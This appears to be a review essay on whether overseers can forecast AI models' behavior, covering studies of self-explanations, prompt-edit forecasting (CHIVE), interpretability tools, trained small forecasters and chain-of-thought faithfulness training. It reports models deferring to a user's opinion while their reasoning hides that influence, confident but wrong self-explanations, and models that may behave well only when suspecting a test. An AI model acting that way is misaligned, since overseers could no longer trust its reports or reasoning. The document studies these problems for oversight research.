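A strong overseer might not need the target's explanation if it could write an equally good one. Mayne and colleagues tested something close to this. They replaced each target's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, and had the predictors forecast again. These are the gains for the three strongest models in each family:

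| Target family | NSG with the target's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the target's own explanation led to more accurate predictions than another model's did. The researchers report that this holds even when the other model is stronger, and they take it as evidence of privileged access. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to leave, but GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position. When the record was altered so that she had more education and had stayed longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors forecast both answers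 correctly from each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the explanations were swapped.

The difference is small in practice. Another model's explanation delivered roughly 90% of the benefit of the target's own. Without any explanation, the predictors were right about 72% of the time, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG amounts to only about 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred. An overseer with a good explanation from another model would lose little by ignoring the target's own. The difference was larger, at 3.4 to 8.9 points, in a separate comparison between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 at several levels of reasoning, but most of the benefit still didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

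The comparison may also underrate what a strong overseer could do. Each outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and none had seen the target's past answers. A strong model that had read a few hundred of them might have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company. As evidence of self-knowledge, the result has the same gap as the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3, because the researchers left out explanations from other models in the target's family.

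### Which kinds of explanation help

The form of an explanation can matter more than its author. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several forms on a reading test. Three small targets answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5 mini forecast their answers to a different question about the same passage. Some explanations came from the targets. Others came from a method that alters parts of the passage to find which ones influence the answer most. The table gives the rise in the percentage of forecasts that exactly matched the target's answer:

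| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The target's explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped prediction most. Quoting the most influential sentence helped much more than the explanation the target model gave after answering, but the gains fell to about 2 points when a language model rewrote the influential evidence as fluent prose.

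Here, too, most of the benefit wasn't specific to the target. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved forecasts of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning mainly conveys information about the task. It may sometimes also contain the answer. In both examples they print, the reasoning appears to discuss the altered question, which would make the forecast much easier. When they trained small models to imitate the targets, reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped. They take this as a sign that leaked answers don't explain all of the benefit.

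Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations helped predictors more than their full reasoning did. The reasoning was about five times as long, so the deciding factors may have been harder to find. The tasks also differ, since reasoning about a passage can reveal facts relevant to the next question, whereas an explanation of a diagnosis mostly shows how the target weighs symptoms.

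### Whether stronger predictors forecast better

Mayne and colleagues' study directly tests predictor strength, because its five predictors forecast from the same kind of evidence without training on the target. Three were open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were more capable. The last two columns show how often each predicted a change when the target's answer had stayed the same.

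| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

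The stronger predictors were more accurate, by about 10 to 14 points without explanations and 4 to 7 points with them. Explanations helped them less, closing slightly under a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with about a third for the open models. Qwen3 32B with explanations did about as well as GPT-5 mini without them, so reading the target's explanation helped the weaker predictor roughly as much as switching to the stronger model would have.

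The exact size of the lead is uncertain because the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are based on about 19,700 forecasts each and the others on about 122,000, so the two groups probably cover different mixes of targets. The study also gives the accuracy for each of the 18 targets, averaged over all five predictors. Those averages imply that the two stronger models also led on the full set, by about 10 points without explanations and 2 or 3 with them.

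All five predictors overestimated how often the target's answer would change, the weaker ones most of all, and this difference may account for much of the stronger models' lead. A rule that always repeated the target's first answer would never make this mistake, but Mayne and colleagues don't report how well such a rule would score. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from a better understanding of the target rather than a better estimate of how rarely a small alteration changes the answer.

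Hong and Roth's earlier 2026 paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared a weaker predictor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a stronger one, GPT-4.1. Both predicted three models' answers to general-knowledge questions altered in seven ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some". Seeing the models' explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

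Most of these gains come from the scoring. The predictors could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. When the target was GPT-4, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of guessing from about 53% to 84% of questions, and GPT-4.1's from 65% to 82%. Both models' guesses were right about 84% of the time without explanations and 86% or 87% with them. Without explanations, the stronger predictor guessed more often, but its guesses were hardly more accurate. These averages are approximate because a few of the published figures show more correct forecasts than total forecasts.

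People, who had to guess every time, also gained little from the explanations. The 28 volunteers forecast GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. An explanation can therefore make an overseer more confident in a forecast without making the forecast much more accurate.

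Mayne and colleagues note that none of their predictors was state of the art, and that more capable ones might extract more from explanations or need them less. Every question in their tests had two possible answers, which leaves out most of what models do. The prompt edits that Karvonen and colleagues take from real conversations cover a wider range of behavior.

The prompts described the target as a doctor, an analyst or an ethics evaluator, never as a language model, so they gave predictors no reason to use information about AI assistants, let alone about GPT-5.2 or Gemma. The stronger models' lead shows that they are better at predicting what a reasonable judge would decide and at applying someone else's stated reasons to a new case. A predictor told which model it was forecasting might do even better, but this experiment didn't test that.

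## Predicting how prompt edits change a model's responses

A model's odd behavior in real conversations often depends on a prompt detail that nobody thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds such behavior and looks for its cause by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. They then turn the results into forecasting questions.

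### From an odd response to a forecasting question

The pipeline takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each from the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a fixed yes-or-no question that defines the behavior. An Opus agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behavior.

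In the case of the renamed parameters, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. One function in it, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Gemma still made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, and 73% of the time when a comment explained what the parameters do. Gemma apparently makes the mistake because the names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range.

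Each forecasting question is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out changes between 15 and 50 points makes it less likely that sampling noise decides a label. For example, the claim about renaming both parameters is true, because that edit changed the error rate by about 83 points. A claim about removing the rest of the script would be false, because that edit changed the rate by only about 6 points.

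The investigating agent found every false claim promising enough to test, so a predictor can't reject one just because it sounds silly. The researchers also dropped claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This reduced the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294, of which 53% are true, so a predictor that always gave the same answer would score at most 53%.

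### How well frontier models forecast the effects

Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation, a description of the behavior, how often it originally occurred and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had not been trained on the target and had no record of the target's other behavior. For Gemma, it correctly classified 73% of true claims and 74% of false ones, with an AUROC of 0.814. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.81.

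GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 on the Gemma claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793. GPT-5.5's score makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8 did well only because an earlier Opus model had run the investigations. All three predictors are frontier models, so we can't infer much from the small differences between them about how a much weaker model would do.

Being able to do the target model's task is of limited help to a predictor here. Any of these models can work out the range of randomNum, but they have to identify which detail of the prompt caused Gemma's error. Their skill at this probably comes mostly from general knowledge of how language models make mistakes. It is hard to say whether 0.81 is a good score, because nobody knows how many of these effects can be predicted without running the edited prompt.

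The even split between true and false claims also makes the forecasts look more useful than they would be in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 possible edits mattered, a predictor with Opus's success rates would catch about 37 of them but also raise about 250 false alarms. It would probably raise fewer on ordinary edits, since most would be less plausible causes than the ones in the test.

Seeing the target's reasoning may help. The pipeline's AUROC was 0.87 on Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, though on a different set of claims. The reasoning can also mislead. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was listed last, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

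### Tools that read the target's internal activity

If a target has useful information about its own states, a tool that reads those states might pass some of it on to an outside predictor. Karvonen and colleagues let each predictor call one of three such tools up to five times. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes in free text the activity at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into features, each with a short label. In earlier studies, all three had helped investigators find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model.

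None of them improved the forecasts for Gemma, as these AUROCs show:

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or showing more words per call made no difference, and neither did leaving another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

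The predictors did use the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, which could help or mislead them. On the randomNum claims, the autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which Karvonen and colleagues say helped the predictor see that the names caused the behavior. In another case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The user had never mentioned it. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of a different tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. It lowered its probability for the claim, which was true, from 0.56 to 0.32.

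The researchers' main explanation is that the tools describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior but don't connect them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only three cases. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation. Combining the clues with Opus's forecasts raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

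The tools also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Internal activity may still hold useful information that the tools fail to extract. In the studies with hidden quirks, the training often left traces unrelated to the prompt, which are easier to notice than the influence of one ordinary detail. In a note added to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers calls the test fair but says he expected such tools to help most where editing the prompt is difficult. One example is finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A wrong reading would also be hardest to catch in those cases.

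### Training small models on the same kind of claims

Karvonen and colleagues next trained two target models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behavior. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model saw its own conversation and a claim, then answered "yes" or "no". Opus had investigated the smaller model, so some of the benefit might have come from a stronger model's choice of experiments. To address this, the researchers had the larger model investigate itself.

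On new claims, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 and well above their own scores before training. The results were similar for conversations from WildChat and from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models in situations designed to reveal bad behavior. On the filtered WildChat claims, Qwen3-8B scored 0.001 below Opus and the 397B model scored 0.013 above it, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

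Both trained models scored slightly higher than Opus when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for the larger model. The gain was concentrated in claims with a vague mechanism, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. Training seems to help most where the cause is hard to reason out.

These results don't show whether a larger predictor learns more from the same data. The 8B and 397B models forecast different targets, and the larger model's behavior may be harder to predict. Comparing either model with Opus is also unfair because Opus wasn't trained on the claims.

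A separate experiment tested whether the benefit depends on self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and trained separate copies of both on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own, and all four trained models matched or nearly matched Opus.

Li and colleagues had found a large self-advantage for Qwen when they trained the same two models to predict the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that on varied claims a model must learn the target's general habits before inside information can help, and that this learning might take more data than they had. They also cite the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama 3 as having found no privileged access, but that is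 true only of a test with planted hints, not of the experiment's main result.

Relevant training data can therefore make up for a very large difference in general capability. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers with a single word can match one of the strongest models of 2026 on this task, even when the target is a different model. Capability clearly also helps, because Opus reached the same level without training on claims, while the untrained targets were far behind. A strong model trained on the same record might do better than either.

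It is less clear whether the small models learned the target's habits, the habits of chatbots in general, or just which kinds of claim tend to be true in this pipeline. Training a model on claims about Qwen and testing it on claims about Llama would help separate these possibilities.

Tests with planted hints, which didn't appear in the training data, give some evidence against the last possibility. In one test, a user asks whether someone behaved badly and adds an opinion. In the other, an exam question comes with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The predictor predicts whether removing the opinion or hint would change the target's answer. The table gives approximate accuracies (guessing scores 50%), calculated from the published rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers.

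| Target | What the prompt contains | Target, untrained | Target, trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every case, but Opus was more accurate in three of the four. The larger target learned more than its accuracy shows. It rarely answered "yes", but it ranked the cases much better than those answers suggest. Opus probably also had an advantage on the exam questions because it could answer them correctly. When a hint points to the correct option, the target would often have chosen that option anyway.

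### Planted hints against general questions

Hints are a convenient test because the experimenter knows where the influence is, but success on them may not carry over to other cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained target models by rewarding reasoning that lets a predictor correctly forecast the target's answer to an altered question. If the reasoning leads to a wrong forecast, the target rewrites it, and the new version becomes a training example if it leads to a correct one.

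In one case, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's donut, and the user adds, "I think the answer is no". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, the model reasoned that the answer should be "yes" but that it would go along with the user. A predictor can tell from this later reasoning that the answer would change if the user's opinion were removed.

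Training improved the score by about 35 points with planted hints, but by only about 2 points on general questions, where the alteration might reverse the question or ask about something similar. The two figures use different measures, however. For hints, Hase and Potts used

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor catches and FPR is its rate of false alarms. This score is very low for a predictor that almost never reports a hint's influence, even if its plain accuracy is high. On one dataset, training raised the share caught from 12% to 87%. The score for general questions is plain accuracy, which was often around 75% before training and so had less room to rise. The contrast between 35 and 2 therefore overstates the difference, though 2 points is a small gain by any measure.

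The general questions were also harder by design, because Hase and Potts kept only those where the target and the predictor disagreed about the right answer. The predictor therefore couldn't succeed by solving the question itself. Even the 2-point gain didn't always come from better reasoning. On two of the four main datasets, forecasts made without the reasoning also improved, because the target had become more consistent. There was no gain on MMLU.

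Learning to admit the influence of hints didn't make a model's reasoning more informative about general questions. It even carried over poorly to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favor of an answer but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. Training on the CHIVE claims transferred better, from varied behavior to planted hints, perhaps because the claims covered many more kinds of influence. But the type of data may not be the only reason, since Karvonen and colleagues trained models to forecast, while Hase and Potts trained them to write revealing reasoning.

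Hase and Potts also compared targets of different sizes. Before training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35% on new kinds of hint, so the larger model's reasoning was no more revealing. After training, the smaller model scored 61% and the larger scored 70%. A stronger target may learn more from this training, although the 235-billion-parameter model did not clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter one.

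### Explanations that mislead strong predictors

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two target models to explain their own odd behavior, using the investigators' reports as examples. Each report lists the likely causes, the edits that support them and the hypotheses that failed. The researchers then gave the models' explanations to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, and compared the predictors' forecasts with those made from the conversation alone.

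The untrained targets' explanations made no difference. The trained targets' explanations helped the weakest predictors, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, but hurt the strongest, including Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B has about as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, so parameter count doesn't explain why the explanations helped one and hurt the other.

The trained targets wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Even unreliable explanations can improve a weak predictor's forecasts, because it has little idea which edits matter. A strong predictor already forecasts well from the conversation, so a wrong explanation can make its forecasts worse, especially since it is better able to work out what a specific explanation implies. In Mayne and colleagues' study, where the targets explained simpler decisions, explanations helped every predictor, though the stronger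 ones gained less.

The tests with hints show how unreliable the explanations could be. The trained Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The 397B model distinguished these cases better, at 61% and 31%.

Opus was also less reliable at explaining behavior than at predicting the effect of a specific edit. When asked why Qwen3-8B had agreed with the user, Opus attributed the agreement to the user's opinion every time. When asked whether removing the opinion would change Qwen3-8B's answer, Opus answered "yes" in 67% of the cases where it would and 12% of those where it wouldn't.

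## Small trained forecasters against large prompted ones

A small forecaster trained on prompt edits can match Claude Opus 4.8, and one trained on graded answers can beat a prompted model four times its size. Levy and colleagues directly compared trained copies of two small reasoning models with prompted GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Forecasting from one reasoning trace

The targets were OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. Both write long reasoning before they answer. The forecaster sees a prompt, the target's reasoning and its answer. In the rerun consistency task, it forecasts the chance that the target would give the same answer again. In the counterfactual sensitivity task, it forecasts how much removing each piece of the prompt would reduce the rate of that answer.

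The prompts came from three datasets: claims to check against Wikipedia evidence (FEVEROUS), logic puzzles made of short statements (RuleTaker) and mathematical word problems (TreeCut). Qwen's reasoning on TreeCut was too long for the researchers' budget, so they tested it on the other two. They ran the target ten times on each prompt and ten more times on each version with a piece removed. If $c$ is the share of original runs that gave the answer, and $c_{-s}$ the share after removing piece $s$, the quantity to forecast is

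$$\text{sensitivity}(s) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c - c_{-s}}{c}\right)$$

For example, if OLMo judges a claim supported in all ten runs with the full evidence, but in only three when one item is removed, that item's sensitivity is 0.7.

The forecaster starts as a copy of the target, with a small added network that outputs a number instead of text, and training adjusts the whole copy. A language model processes text from left to right, so scores computed on the prompt can't reflect the reasoning or answer that follows. For counterfactual sensitivity, the researchers therefore repeated the prompt after the answer and took the scores from the repeated prompt. For rerun consistency, the added network combines information from the whole trace into one score. Each forecast takes a single pass through the model.

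These are the rank correlations between forecasts and measured behavior, which depend only on whether the forecaster puts cases in the right order:

| Target | Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
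| Qwen3.5-2B | Rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The trained forecaster did better in every comparison, though its lead over Opus on OLMo's counterfactual sensitivity was only 0.041 (interval 0.013 to 0.068). Levy and colleagues estimate that it used less than 1/10,000 of the frontier models' computation, but they don't show how they calculated this. The estimate covers making the forecasts but not the many runs needed to produce the training data, so the method saves computation only if someone needs many forecasts about the same target.

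OLMo was also given the frontier models' task, without being trained for it. Reading its own traces, it scored at most 0.226 on counterfactual sensitivity and 0.159 on rerun consistency. The frontier models did much better with the same information about the same target. Among untrained predictors, then, greater capability helped a lot, even when the weaker model was predicting itself.

### Unfamiliar kinds of question

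The small forecaster's lead depended on training with the same kind of question. Levy and colleagues trained further versions on two datasets and tested them on the third. Set beside the frontier models' scores for each dataset, the results for OLMo look like this:

| Dataset | Forecast | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | Sensitivity | 0.660 | 0.368 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
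| RuleTaker | Sensitivity | 0.668 | 0.446 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| TreeCut | Sensitivity | 0.840 | 0.650 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| FEVEROUS | Consistency | 0.580 | 0.242 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| RuleTaker | Consistency | 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| TreeCut | Consistency | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

The forecaster trained on all three datasets had the best score in five of the six rows. When the test dataset was left out of training, the forecaster did worse than both frontier models in five of the six. About 600 further training steps on the new dataset restored most of the lead. The skill did carry over to a close variant, since a forecaster that had seen no numerical claims from FEVEROUS still beat both frontier models on them.

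This is a serious limit for an overseer, because a forecaster is most useful where nobody has run the target much, and there the prompted frontier model seems to be the better choice. Levy and colleagues say deployment would require training on a much wider range of tasks.

### Training or kinship

The forecaster starts from the target's weights, so its success could come from training or from its similarity to the target. The OLMo experiments varied both. The first row differs slightly from the main result because it uses a different method for choosing the final version of the forecaster.

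| Predictor of OLMo | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo's weights, all trained | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| The same, without the reasoning trace | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Random starting weights, all trained | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo's weights, only the added network trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.690 | 0.308 |

One version of the forecaster kept OLMo's weights fixed and trained only the added network. It beat Opus on rerun consistency but did very badly on counterfactual sensitivity. A second version, trained from random weights, did equally well on rerun consistency and much better on counterfactual sensitivity, where it was still worse than Opus. The full forecaster, which started from OLMo's weights and was fully trained, beat these two versions on both tasks.

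Levy and colleagues conclude that strong performance requires starting from the target's weights, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. Starting from random weights removes the forecaster's connection to OLMo, but it also removes everything OLMo had learned about language and logic. A better test would start from a different pretrained model of similar size, which they did not try.

The table also qualifies the paper's claim that the reasoning trace contains information that ordinary reading misses. Removing the trace sharply reduced the score for rerun consistency but hardly changed the score for counterfactual sensitivity. For counterfactual sensitivity, the forecaster seems to have learned which parts of a prompt OLMo's answers depend on, and it needed only the prompt and the answer to apply what it had learned.

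The earlier results on prompt edits and on Llama's internal states suggest that kinship matters less for predicting behavior than for describing internal activity.

Even for internal activity, an outside model can do well on some tasks. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) recorded a reader model's activity on a prompt and trained a small network to forecast from it a target model's average activity while writing its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, the forecasts explained 81% of the variance for Qwen3.5-9B and 82% for Google's Gemma 4 12B. With each target as its own reader, the figures were 86% and 85%. Average activity probably reflects the topic and format of an answer more than habits specific to the target, so it may be unusually easy to forecast from an unrelated model.

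### Bargaining with unfamiliar agents

The frontier models in the OLMo experiments had no examples of how the target behaved when rerun. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave the large prompted model a record to learn from.

The targets were 91 agents that students had built for a university competition, counting revised versions separately. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, but differed in instructions, control code and fixed rules. In one game, two agents divided a sum of money over several rounds, and delay could reduce its value. In the other, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. The predictor had to forecast whether the target would accept an offer and what it would offer next.

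The trained system combines a small language model with TabPFN, a statistical predictor that makes forecasts from tables of labeled examples. The language model, which has 1 to 2 billion parameters, reads the game so far as if it had to make the target's decision. The system discards the model's answer but passes its internal state to TabPFN, along with the offers, the dialogue and the rules of the game. TabPFN's examples are up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents, plus the target's decisions in up to 16 earlier games. The competitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose prompt contained the current game and the same earlier games by the target.

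These are the AUROCs for predicting acceptance in the price negotiation, using the best of the three small models:

| Earlier games by the target | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 0.713 | 0.833 |
| 16 | 0.785 | 0.852 |

With no earlier games to read, Gemini was no better than chance, even though the targets ran on the same model or a close relative. The trained system already scored 0.808 because it had seen how other agents behave in such games, and 16 games by the target added only 0.044. In the bargaining game, the target's record mattered more, raising the best score from 0.666 to 0.831. Gemini reached about 0.770 there after 16 games.

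Gemini had no access to the 13 other agents' decisions, so the two systems differed in data as well as in size and training. Much of the trained system's advantage comes from that data, as with the cross-model mean. The small language model contributed 4 or 5 points of AUROC after 16 games. Without it, the statistical predictor still scored about 2 points higher than Gemini, a difference small enough to be uncertain.

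Gemini did especially badly at forecasting the size of the next offer. In the bargaining game, its forecasts after 16 games were worse than always guessing the target's average offer, while the trained system explained about two thirds of the variance in a typical agent's offers.

Shapira and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. In a pilot with reasoning on and five agents per game, Gemini roughly matched the trained system after eight bargaining games (0.860 against 0.857) and beat it in negotiation with no earlier games (0.700 against 0.623). But the trained system still led after 16 games in both settings, and reasoning made Gemini worse at negotiation when it had many examples. The researchers estimated that testing all the agents with reasoning would cost $235 and decided against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also much weaker than the best models available in 2026,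 so these results don't show what a frontier model could learn from 16 games.

### A game with known probabilities

In most experiments, researchers can only estimate how likely a target is to do something. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) instead uses simple algorithms as targets in place of language models. The algorithms learn from play by known rules, so researchers can calculate the exact probability of every move. They play a form of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two options each round. The seeker wins if their choices match, and the hider wins if they differ.

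GPT-5.4 saw only the history of each match and forecast the opponent's next move. Its mean squared error was 0.064, or 0.059 when it also had to estimate what the opponent expected from it. A predictor trained on other matches, which saw the same history, had an error of 0.019. GPT-5.4's forecasts were typically off by about 25 percentage points, and the trained predictor's by about 14.

A simple control for such forecasts counts a player's past moves and assumes the player will keep choosing them at the same rate. For GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues report this control only on the model's estimates of what its opponent expects. In a pilot of six matches, GPT-5.4's error was 0.027, about twice the error from counting past moves (0.014). Always answering 50% gave an even lower error of 0.012.

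Qwen2.5-7B, trained to forecast moves and told the opponent's type and settings, had an error of 0.022 over 30 rounds, against 0.050 for the move-counting control. From the eleventh round on, the errors were closer, at 0.028 and 0.034. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore came early, when there were few moves to count.

Qwen still needed information about its target after training. Without the opponent's type and settings, its error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training on examples, half of which lacked these details, lowered its error without them to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a version that always had them during the extra training. The improvement didn't extend to every kind of opponent.

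GPT-5.4 also forecast accurately when it knew enough about the opponent. Given the exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. In another test, replacing its estimate of the opponent's expectation with the true value reduced its error from 0.043 to 0.015. Its difficulty was inferring how the opponent worked from a short record. How far this applies to forecasting language models is unclear, because they have no short set of update rules to put in a prompt.

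### Whether a weaker target is easier to predict

Weak models may behave less consistently than strong ones, which would make them harder to predict, even for a model that can do nearly everything they can. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured this consistency in nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

Each model received 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with three prompts for a probability and 13 for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least one in three, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. A model that maximized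 expected points would take the bet exactly when it would screen the patient.

The predictor was a statistical model that describes each case by a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as how strongly the target believes that, say, the patient is ill. The chance that the target says yes to prompt $j$ is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The value of $\alpha_j$ reflects how readily the target says yes to that prompt, and $\beta_j$ how sharply its answer depends on its belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated these values from other cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the target's stated probabilities and predicted its decisions, then did the reverse.

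For the most capable models, the predictor ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, on a measure that extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. It did much worse on weaker models, and its scores broadly followed the models' order on a general capability index. The gap between strong and weak models grew when the predictor was tested on subjects or wordings it had not been fitted to. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

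Weaker models' decisions also depended more on the wording. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. But a steady reluctance to bet can't explain their low scores, because the predictor learns separate values for each prompt. The remaining explanations are randomness and sensitivity to details that a single number can't capture. The researchers collected only one response to each prompt, so they can't tell which is responsible. Randomness would mean that weaker models have a lower noise ceiling, while a more capable predictor or a longer record might help if the cause is sensitivity to details.

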